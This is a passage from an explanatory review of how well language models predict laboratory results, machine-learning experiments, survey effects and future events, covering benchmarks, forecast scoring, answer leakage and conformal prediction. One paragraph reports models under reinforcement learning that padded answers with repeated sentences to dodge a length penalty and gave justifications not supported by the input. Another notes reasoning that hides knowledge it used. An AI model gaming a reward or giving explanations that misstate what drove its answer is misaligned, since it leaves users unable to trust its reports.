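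These averages depend on how Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks. Their experts avoided groups in which the outcome simply rises or falls with one factor, such as concentration. They then ran pilot tests and selected 71 of the 100 tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores. The other 29 ensured that each subfield had a task. The best score of 0.478 therefore doesn't estimate how well a model would rank the experiments chemists ordinarily run. The selection could also distort comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and the other models.

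The results of the public tasks were also online. The rules forbade agents to look them up, but in 110 of 1,300 runs a tool returned something that identified the source paper. Those runs beat chance 41 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for other runs on the same tasks, so leakage through search probably had little effect. Leakage through training is harder to rule out, because agents disclosed some recollection of results in 42 per cent of their reports.

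The private tasks avoid both problems, because their results were unpublished and Tu and colleagues didn't use model scores to choose the tasks. Twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked these experiments significantly better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had completed only two tasks. Among configurations that completed at least nine, averages ranged from 0.206 to 0.405.

This is good evidence that the models can predict something about laboratory results that they could not have looked up. But chance is an easy baseline to beat. In the gene experiments, complex AI models predicted less accurately than a rule that just added two effects together. Tu and colleagues compare the agents with random rankings and not with practising chemists, so the scores don't measure how much a model would add to a chemist's judgement.

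Performance on the private tasks also varied a lot. In two of them, agents ranked solutions of a lithium salt in a single solvent. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the solutions by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by electrochemical window, the range of voltages a solution can withstand before it reacts. Success on the first task was therefore a poor guide to the second, where the rankings were at best about as good as random. The reference class has to take account of the quantity being measured as well as the material.

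### Why more calculation did not help

Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort. The maximum-effort runs typically took 4.8 times as long and scored 0.022 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Given these data, the extra effort is unlikely to raise the score by more than 0.031. At maximum effort, the agent usually wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that draft was as good as the final version. When it later reversed the order of two experiments, the change was no more likely to be correct than a comparable random one.

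Long calculations do not always help. In one task, the agents had to rank eight boron-containing molecules by fluorescence quantum yield, the share of absorbed light that a molecule re-emits. All thirteen configurations ran quantum-chemical calculations, in runs of about five to eight hours. Four ranked the molecules mainly by how strongly they emit light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Five ranked them by the other ways an excited molecule loses energy, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The yield depends on the competition between emission and these other processes, so even an accurate calculation of emission alone could give the wrong order.

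These poor rankings were based on evidence about the molecules, but much of it wasn't relevant to what the experiment measured. An agent that picks the relevant quantity may need very little computation. The best run on a task about cancer cell lines, by DeepSeek's model, took less than 15 minutes and scored 0.809. The model predicted that the three lines whose driving mutation matched the drug's target would do worst under treatment.

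### Agreement between models

Tu and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with the measurements on 81 of the 100 public tasks. Agreement between two configurations averaged 0.52, while their score against the measurements averaged 0.33. A chemist who trusts a ranking more because several models give it may therefore be overconfident.

Models that are partly right should agree to some extent. But if their errors were independent, two models that each correlate with the measurements at 0.33 would correlate with each other at only about 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33, a rough figure because scores varied between tasks). The actual correlation is 0.52, so the models must share many of their errors. Noisy measurements could also produce such a gap, but to explain all of it, noise would have to account for about four-fifths of the variation in the measured outcomes, and the experts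 had avoided groups with very small differences.

One shared assumption is that outcomes rise or fall steadily as a condition changes. The same assumption produces the chemist's predicted yield of 100 per cent at 90 degrees. When experiments in a group differed in a numerical condition such as temperature, a quarter of the predicted rankings followed it almost perfectly, compared with 11 per cent of the measured rankings. In a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, ten of the thirteen configurations submitted rankings that rose or fell steadily with temperature, although the measured results were nearly unrelated to it. The benchmark makes this assumption look more harmful than it usually is, because its builders avoided groups where a simple trend gives the right answer.

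A task on copper-gold electrodes is an even clearer example. Seven configurations submitted the same order, which followed the proportion of gold to copper, and scored −0.03. Four submitted the exact reverse and scored 0.03. GLM-5.3 calculated reaction energies on each alloy surface, submitted an order that didn't follow the composition, and scored 0.54.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. Models generally scored higher on tasks where they agreed more, and a ranking that averaged all their answers scored 0.081 above the average submission. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models but not errors they share. On one cancer task, eleven configurations had an agreement of 0.90 but an average score of only 0.27. The models probably learned many of their assumptions from the same literature, so five models that agree about the yield at 90 degrees count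 as far fewer than five independent opinions.

### Predicting whether a machine-learning idea will work

Machine-learning experiments need only computer time, so researchers can produce hundreds of new results to test predictions against. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight past programming competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. They started with a middling program for each task. Three language models proposed changes, made them and trained the new versions. In one case, Fable 5.1 added a second classifier and averaged its predictions with those of the first, which reduced the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361.

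This produced 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 because a run had failed or a model had given no usable prediction, leaving 269 for analysis. Five models received the current program, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and then predicted the new score. To compare score changes across tasks, the researchers divided each change by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the changes on that task.

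The best correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.7, which gives an R² of 0.49. The models were better at predicting whether an idea would help or hurt, and Opus 5.5 got this right for 82 per cent of ideas.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
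| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is the square root of R². To see why, suppose a researcher has ten ideas and runs only the one the model ranks highest, and that predicted and actual changes both follow bell curves. The highest of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the best idea's actual change and the highest prediction are each about 1.54 standard deviations above their own averages, with each measured in its own standard deviations.

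With a correlation of 0.7, an idea whose prediction is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean will, on average, produce an actual change 0.7 × 1.54, or 1.08, standard deviations above the mean. The researcher therefore gets 1.08/1.54, or 70 per cent, of the best idea's gain. The 1.54 cancels out, so the share is the same for any number of ideas.

This gain is relative to the average idea, so if the average idea makes a program worse, the model's first choice may not improve it. The actual changes also don't fit a bell curve very well, since most were close to zero.

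The choice of ideas may also have made them easier to tell apart. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve the score, and in the other half they asked for plausible ideas that would worsen it. A researcher choosing among ideas that are all meant to help would probably find them more alike, which could lower a model's R².

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects toxic comments and 0.39 for the one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. The overall figure of 0.49 is therefore a poor guide to how accurate predictions will be for a new task.

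Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Even a well-calibrated forecaster with limited information would underestimate large changes, because it can't tell which ideas will have extreme results. The underestimates therefore don't mean that the model was too cautious.

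A researcher who has only the prediction needs to know how large the actual change usually is when the model predicts a change of a certain size. We can get this by dividing R² by the slope of the line that relates predicted changes to actual ones. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 and the slope was 0.61, which gives about 0.8. So when it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, the figure was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure, all five models overestimated the changes.

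More reasoning seemed to help here, unlike in the laboratory tasks. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, although only the second gain was clearly larger than chance. Reasoning may help because the program and the change to it specify most of the experiment, so a model can work through the consequences. The three strongest models did somewhat worse when they received the idea without the code.

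### Predicting how people respond in surveys

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested a language model on social science experiments in a 2026 article in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments by recording their plans in advance.

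The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people, the text that participants had read, and the questions that participants had answered. GPT-4 estimated how each hypothetical person would respond, and the team compared the simulated answers between conditions. For example, if average support for a policy was 62 out of 100 among simulated people who had read a message and 58 among those who hadn't, the predicted effect of the message was 4 points.

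The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have recalled the results. The team also tested the model on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments. Correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

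Some fluent models predict experimental results poorly. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, almost the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

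The economist Steve Bickley points out that, in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong. A researcher who relied on such predictions could choose the best message but would recruit about a quarter of the people needed to detect its effect. Halving the predictions would help only if the model exaggerated the next experiment's effects by the same factor, which is itself an untested prediction.

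Accurate averages also don't guarantee accurate predictions about individuals, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out about the study's preprint. Errors about different people can cancel out. GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, but Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

Predictions are also weaker for interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as they were with the gene models. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 as a simulated participant in 154 published psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this work, reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. GPT-4 did this poorly on interactions even though it may have learned about some of the experiments in training.

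### Whether the model has to resemble people

Critics of simulated participants argue that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model responds for the same reasons people do. *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (Nautilus, 2026) compares this to using a digital clock to predict an analogue one. The digital clock shows where the analogue clock's hands will be at any hour, but someone who used it to predict whether the analogue clock ticks would be wrong.

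Researchers fine-tuned Centaur, a language model, on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology studies. It closely predicted people's responses in experiments it had never seen. But it judged cutting off an elder's beard to shame him morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him. The two descriptions differ by one letter, and a test in which similarly worded questions always have similar meanings wouldn't reveal the problem.

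A more capable model may not be a better substitute for a person. According to Nautilus, the linguists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen found that as language models got better at predicting words, they at first also got better at predicting how long people take to read a text. More powerful models then got worse at predicting reading times, probably because they don't have the limited memory that slows people down. GPT-4's success in surveys therefore doesn't guarantee that its successors will do better at every prediction about people.

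The analogy doesn't undermine the survey results. A digital clock is a reliable guide to where the hands of an analogue clock are, even though the two work differently, and GPT-4 could likewise be a reliable guide to the average effect of a message on Americans. The difference in mechanism matters for new kinds of questions, where the user can't assume that the model and people will still agree.

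Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, observe that researchers have little guidance on when simulated answers support valid conclusions about people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace human participants and recommend combining them with human answers. In the simplest version, researchers use a model to predict the answers of 10,000 people, then question 500 of those people, chosen at random. If the model's predictions for all 10,000 average 60, and the 500 real answers are on average 5 points lower than the predictions for the same people, the corrected estimate is 55.

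This method works even when the model is inaccurate, because it uses the human answers to correct the predictions' average error. More accurate predictions make the estimate more precise. But the human answers come from the new experiment, so the correction isn't available to someone who needs a prediction before questioning anyone.

### Training on past outcomes

A model could also learn from the results of earlier experiments. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried this on machine-learning research. They assembled 11,488 pairs of language-processing methods with known results from public leaderboards. A model received a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without names, dates or results, and had to predict which method had scored higher.

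They fine-tuned small models, with 8 billion adjustable numbers each, on most of the pairs and tested them on 869 others. Each test presented the two ideas in both orders and counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Qwen3-8B scored 20 per cent before fine-tuning, or 25 per cent when it reasoned first, and 77.1 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without this fine-tuning, scored 61.1 per cent.

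No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets covered the same years and many of the same leaderboards, so the test was closer to interpolation than to forecasting. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the same trained model scored 45.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent, so the small model's advantage disappeared. This set also included pairs with nearly equal results, which may explain part of the drop. On another team's set of 1,750 pairs from various fields, the best of the small models scored 67.5 per cent.

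The trained models may have learned some regularities that are true but of limited use, such as that newer methods usually beat older ones on leaderboards. When one idea was much better than the other, nearly all the trained models predicted more accurately if the better idea was also the newer one, so they had probably picked up signs of age from the descriptions. This helps with a leaderboard that covers several years, but not when a researcher is choosing between two new ideas.

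Mule and colleagues also used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models that explain their choices. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before answering, yet it still scored 72.7 per cent. Another often gave superficial justifications, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A third model, first trained on explanations from published papers, reasoned coherently and scored 71.4 per cent. Its reasons are easier to check, but coherence alone doesn't show that they determined its answer.

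Outcome feedback can therefore supply empirical grounding in both senses. The model's predictions derive from real results, because it was corrected in training whenever it preferred the idea that lost, and they are fairly reliable for similar pairs. But training rewards any pattern that accompanies success, whether or not it causes success, and doesn't show the user which patterns the model has learned. Without test results, the user would have no reason to trust the predictions even though they are reliable, just as BonJour's clairvoyant has no reason to trust his reliable power.

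### Why predictions succeed in some fields and not in others

The scores in these studies use different scales and samples, so we can't compare them directly to learn whether chemistry is harder to predict than public opinion. Tu and colleagues favoured difficult rankings, while Bansal and colleagues included both ideas meant to help and ideas meant to hurt.

There are still reasons to expect language models to do better at survey experiments. The treatment is usually a text and the outcome is an opinion, and the training data contain a vast number of opinions about texts. The experiments in the *Nature* study also averaged about 1,700 participants, so individual quirks largely cancel out. The result of a laboratory experiment, by contrast, may depend on a process that its description doesn't mention.

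Another advantage of machine-learning experiments is that a program specifies almost completely what will happen. When two models separately carried out the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly the same for 58. Most of the exceptions were vague ideas or failed runs. Predictions were still poor on some tasks, so a complete description isn't enough if the model can't work out what follows from it.

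Differences between tasks within a field may matter more than differences between fields. Tu and colleagues detected no difference between chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, whose average scores lay between 0.29 and 0.39, but the averages for individual tasks ranged from −0.163 to 0.698. The models tended to do well when one familiar influence dominated the outcome, and badly when influences interacted or a trend reversed. Conductivity was probably easy to predict because it depends strongly on well-documented properties of the solvent, such as how easily it flows. The chemist asking about 90 degrees would find a model's record on reactions whose yields peak and then fall more useful than its average score in chemistry.

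## Forecasts of future events and the model's own confidence

A probability shows how confident a model is that a particular reaction will work, which a ranking of thirteen reactions doesn't. A 95 per cent chance of a usable yield and a 55 per cent chance both mean success is more likely than failure, but a chemist would plan differently for each. Researchers mostly test models' probabilities on public events, such as elections and football matches, because thousands of these have a clear outcome every month.

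### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose the chemist runs five reactions and two of them reach a usable yield. Three forecasters gave these probabilities in advance:

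| Forecaster | The two that succeeded | The three that failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100%, 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.10 |
| Model B | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.16 |
| Always 40% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.24 |

Model A was off by 0.5 twice and exactly right three times, so its score is (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. Model A is perfectly calibrated. The reaction it was certain about succeeded, one of the two it rated at 50 per cent succeeded, and neither of the two it ruled out did. But the forecaster who always answered 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated too, because two of the five reactions succeeded. Forty per cent is the *base rate*, the overall frequency of success, and knowing it doesn't help the chemist decide which reaction to run. Model B is badly calibrated, since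 every reaction it rated at 60 per cent succeeded and every one it rated at 40 per cent failed. It still separated the successes from the failures perfectly, and someone who had noticed this pattern in its earlier forecasts could correct its numbers.

The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how these properties combine:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecaster, here 0.24. Resolution measures how far the success rates of a forecaster's different groups lie from the overall rate. Model A has a miscalibration of 0 and a resolution of 0.14, which gives 0.10. For Model B the figures are 0.16 and 0.24, and for the base-rate forecaster both are 0. (Real tests need hundreds of forecasts, because five can look calibrated by luck.)

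### Models against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on an outcome and the price works as a probability. The other half are about figures in databases, such as share prices. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is equivalent to an uninformed guess.

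In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result like this about 41 per cent of the time. It was also the first system to rank above them on market questions, and by August it led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6. An early ranking that uses only database questions placed 17 submissions above the superforecasters.

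Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters were no longer competing. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

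The forecasting site Metaculus has professional forecasters and bots compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, though four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. So two different comparisons put the best AI systems roughly level with expert forecasters, and Good Judgment's objection doesn't apply to the second.

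This record covers ordinary questions about what will happen. A *conditional forecast* concerns what will happen if something else does, such as how a new law would affect crime. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because the condition often never comes true. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

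Alexander also writes that good forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. That miss alone could be bad luck, since one in twenty events with a 5 per cent chance should happen. But because forecasters have made the same mistake every year, their excellent average on other subjects is a poor guide to how well they predict AI progress.

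### What a model infers and what it reads

A model's forecast can be accurate because the model worked it out or because it found someone else's good forecast. One way to separate the two is to remove the model's access to news and prices. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) did this in September with 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the questions and asked for a probability for each.

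On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11 to 15 per cent better than the 0.216 for always answering the base rate. Of two smaller Qwen models, one did about as well as the base rate and the other did worse. Newer Claude models were no better than older ones. The baseline is slightly too strong because the researchers calculated the base rate from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The researchers did not compare the models with the market's prices.

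The researchers intended June 2025 to fall after every model's training cutoff, but their own list gives later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026. Seeing outcomes in training probably didn't raise the Claude models' scores much. Claude Opus 4.1, the only one with a cutoff before June 2025, had the best score, and all four did slightly worse on a separate set of older events, whose outcomes they could have learned in training.

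On ForecastBench, by contrast, forecasters receive each market question with a recent market price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculated that an entrant who submitted this price as their forecast would score about 71 on the market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. The price therefore accounts for almost all of their success.

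Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, which was a little more accurate than the price the entrants had received. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had already singled out these two, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and on that basis both seem to have added something to the price. (The superforecasters had received the price as well.)

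In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the football tournament, held between 11 June and 19 July. The models could search freely and made each forecast about a day before kickoff. Each forecast gave probabilities for a win by either team and a draw, adding up to 100 per cent. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in these three probabilities, so giving each outcome a third would score 0.667. The researchers calculated the market's forecast from bookmakers' odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin.

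| Forecaster | Brier score | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 66.4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 65.4% |

A difference of 0.0017 over 104 matches is too small to show that the market was better than Claude. But the models added little information to the odds. All four picked the same outcome in 92 per cent of matches, and the probability each gave the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

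This correlation doesn't prove that the models copied the odds. Gemini mentioned the betting market in only 12 per cent of its explanations, yet its forecasts were still close to the market's, perhaps because it had read the same team news as the bettors. The models' virtual bets are better evidence of whether their own judgement added anything. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini lost money overall when they bet against the market's favourite. Grok made a profit on such bets but placed only about five. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, bet against the favourite 58 per cent of the time, and lost 18 per cent of its stakes.

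A forecast that follows the market rests on evidence, because traders have an incentive to use whatever they know. But the traders did much of the inference, and a model can use it only where a market exists. There is no market for the yield of the chemist's reaction at 90 degrees, so a test without prices is more relevant to that question. In that test, the models beat the base rate by a modest margin.

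### How answers leak into tests on past events

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often *backtest* a model by asking it about past events. Several early claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters relied on backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes one system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Its developers acknowledged that 1.65 per cent of its search results leaked later information, which could matter when the gap is only 0.003.

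Leakage through training is harder to measure. A model asked in 2026 who would win the 2022 World Cup has learned from thousands of articles that Argentina did. One possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 tournament questions and telling them to use only what was known before January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were old enough to be in every model's training data, and the other 276 were too recent to be in any.

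The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the older questions. If it had fully worked, they would have done equally well on both sets. It removed the most for business (91 per cent) and the least for politics and geopolitics (33 per cent). The researchers suggest that training data repeat the outcomes of famous events so often that the instruction can't stop the models from using them.

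The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions, about events from the last three months of 2024. These events came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. Both models had the same instruction, and DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could have learned, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. This reversal is hard to explain without leakage.

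Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge from after the set date. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8 per cent of the explanations mentioned nothing after that date, but these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did. A model told to forecast the 2024 US election from early 2023 can give probabilities that reflect Joe Biden's withdrawal without mentioning it.

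Leakage can make some models look much better than others. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from the prediction market Manifold. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8 per cent better than small ones that run on a personal computer. When Douven counted only events from after every model's cutoff, the gap shrank to 8.9 per cent. The large models mostly had later cutoffs, so part of their lead was probably recall. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when Douven compared each model with the market's price on its cutoff date, so that the price reflected no later news.

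A safe rule is to test a model's forecasts only on events that happened after its release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that stated training cutoffs can be wrong by a few months, but a model can't have trained on events after its release unless the developer has changed it since. Under this rule, a brand-new model has no past events to be tested on.

### Replaying the past with a frozen archive

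A model with web access can also find the answer to an old question by searching. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replaced the live web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. For each of 216 settled Polymarket questions, they chose a date before the market closed, and the archive returned only text written before that date. A model could still have learned the outcomes in training, so they used nine models that were older than the events.

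Without the archive, six of the nine models did no better than someone who answers 50 per cent every time. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. So these models inferred something from what people had written before the event.

The choice of questions probably makes searching look more useful than it is. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the archive held strong evidence, judged partly by how well earlier posts supported the actual outcome. They also balanced "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83 per cent of the markets in their pool resolved to "no". A model that predicts that most dramatic events will not happen would therefore do better on ordinary questions than on this set.

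Searching the archive made predictions worse on some topics, especially entertainment. Many entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models stayed near this base rate without the archive, but when they searched it, they found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence that the song would reach number one. Although the posts were about the right song and week, the resulting forecasts were less reliable than a guess from the base rate.

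### Models that learned only from old text

Another way to prevent leakage is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Such a model couldn't recall the theory, and physicists could check its answer at once, including its value for how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half the correct value. The finished theory gives the full value, which later observations confirmed. A model that arrived at the full value for sound reasons would have gone beyond the physics in its training data.

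The test would be hard to run well. Modern editions of old books have introductions and notes that could contain the answer. The question could also give it away, since asking the model to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime supplies the central idea. The model would also have to commit to one theory, because physicists were considering several others at the time, and a model that produced fifty theories might include the right one without having any reason to prefer it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than from today, and the model might fail because it had learned too little in general.

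Ye and colleagues mention two projects from 2026 that use date-limited training. Talkie, a model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and training text that ends in 1930. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, since general relativity was well known by then, but researchers could ask the model about later discoveries, such as the neutron in 1932. DatedGPT divides its training text by year, so researchers can match a model to the date of the event they ask about.

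These models are trained without later text, whereas a model instructed to forget that text has still been trained on it. But each new cutoff date requires training another model from scratch, and a cutoff in the past limits the available text. Their forecasts would show what a model of that kind can infer, but not how much of a leading commercial model's success on the same events is recall.

### Whether a model's confidence falls when it should

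All these tests measure average performance. A chemist with a single prediction also needs to know whether the model can answer that particular question. The model's own confidence would be a convenient guide if it dropped on unfamiliar questions.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested this on laboratory experiments, using 405 questions about results in physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and measurements and asks for the outcome. Forty per cent are multiple choice, 32 per cent need a written answer, and 28 per cent need a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. Fifteen models answered without web access, as did human experts. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and they answered questions from their own subfields.

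The models answered 14 to 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20 per cent. Part of these scores could come from guessing. If each multiple-choice question has three or four options and one right answer, guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of 10 to 13 per cent.

The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80 per cent when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave. Their accuracy was not much more closely related to their ratings of confidence and difficulty.

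The experts averaged only 20 per cent overall, so they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. Their judgement was therefore useful mainly because they recognised that they couldn't predict most of the outcomes.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models did better on questions that experts had judged predictable. So the questions did differ in predictability, for the models too, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect this. A laboratory could have its experts pick out the predictable experiments and ask the model only about those, but the experts can already predict those results.

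The models also had trouble recognising which facts were relevant. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when they received expert-selected background knowledge, but usually fell when they wrote their own background notes first. Restating facts that a model already knew tended to help, which suggests that some errors come from failing to apply knowledge rather than lacking it.

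The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the accuracy figures describe an earlier generation. Leakage may also have raised some scores, because the training data of at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seem to extend to July 2025.

The ratings came from asking each model how confident it was, which is only one way to measure confidence. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores for the parts of a protein match later experiments well, but its developers could train those scores against many measured structures. A language model that rates a new experiment from 1 to 5 has probably had much less feedback of that kind. In the World Cup test, all four models were *underconfident*, meaning that the outcomes they favoured happened more often than they had predicted. But the type of question matters, so a model's confidence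 may not err in the same direction on a new subject.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a model's past errors rather than its own confidence to put a range around each new prediction. It guarantees how often such ranges will contain the true value.

Suppose the chemist's model has predicted the yields of 19 reactions that were not in its training data, and the chemist has measured the actual yields. The chemist lists the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. If the 18th error is 8 percentage points, the range for the next reaction is the model's prediction plus or minus 8 percentage points.

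This range will contain the true yield at least 90 per cent of the time if the new reaction is *exchangeable* with the other 19, meaning that any order of the 20 would have been equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, from smallest to largest. The range misses the true yield only if the new error is one of the two largest, which has a 2 in 20 chance. In general, with n past errors and a target of 90 per cent, the chemist uses the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

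The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the guarantee holds for an opaque network or even for the faulty software that always answers 55, though a bad model gets wide ranges. The guarantee also holds for small samples and doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve.

But the guarantee is an average over all new cases and over the sets of 19 reactions the chemist might have measured. If 95 per cent of new reactions use familiar catalysts, the ranges could contain the true value 92 per cent of the time for those reactions and only 50 per cent of the time for reactions with new catalysts, and the overall rate would still be about 90 per cent. A chemist who asks about a new catalyst faces the same reference-class problem as reliabilism.

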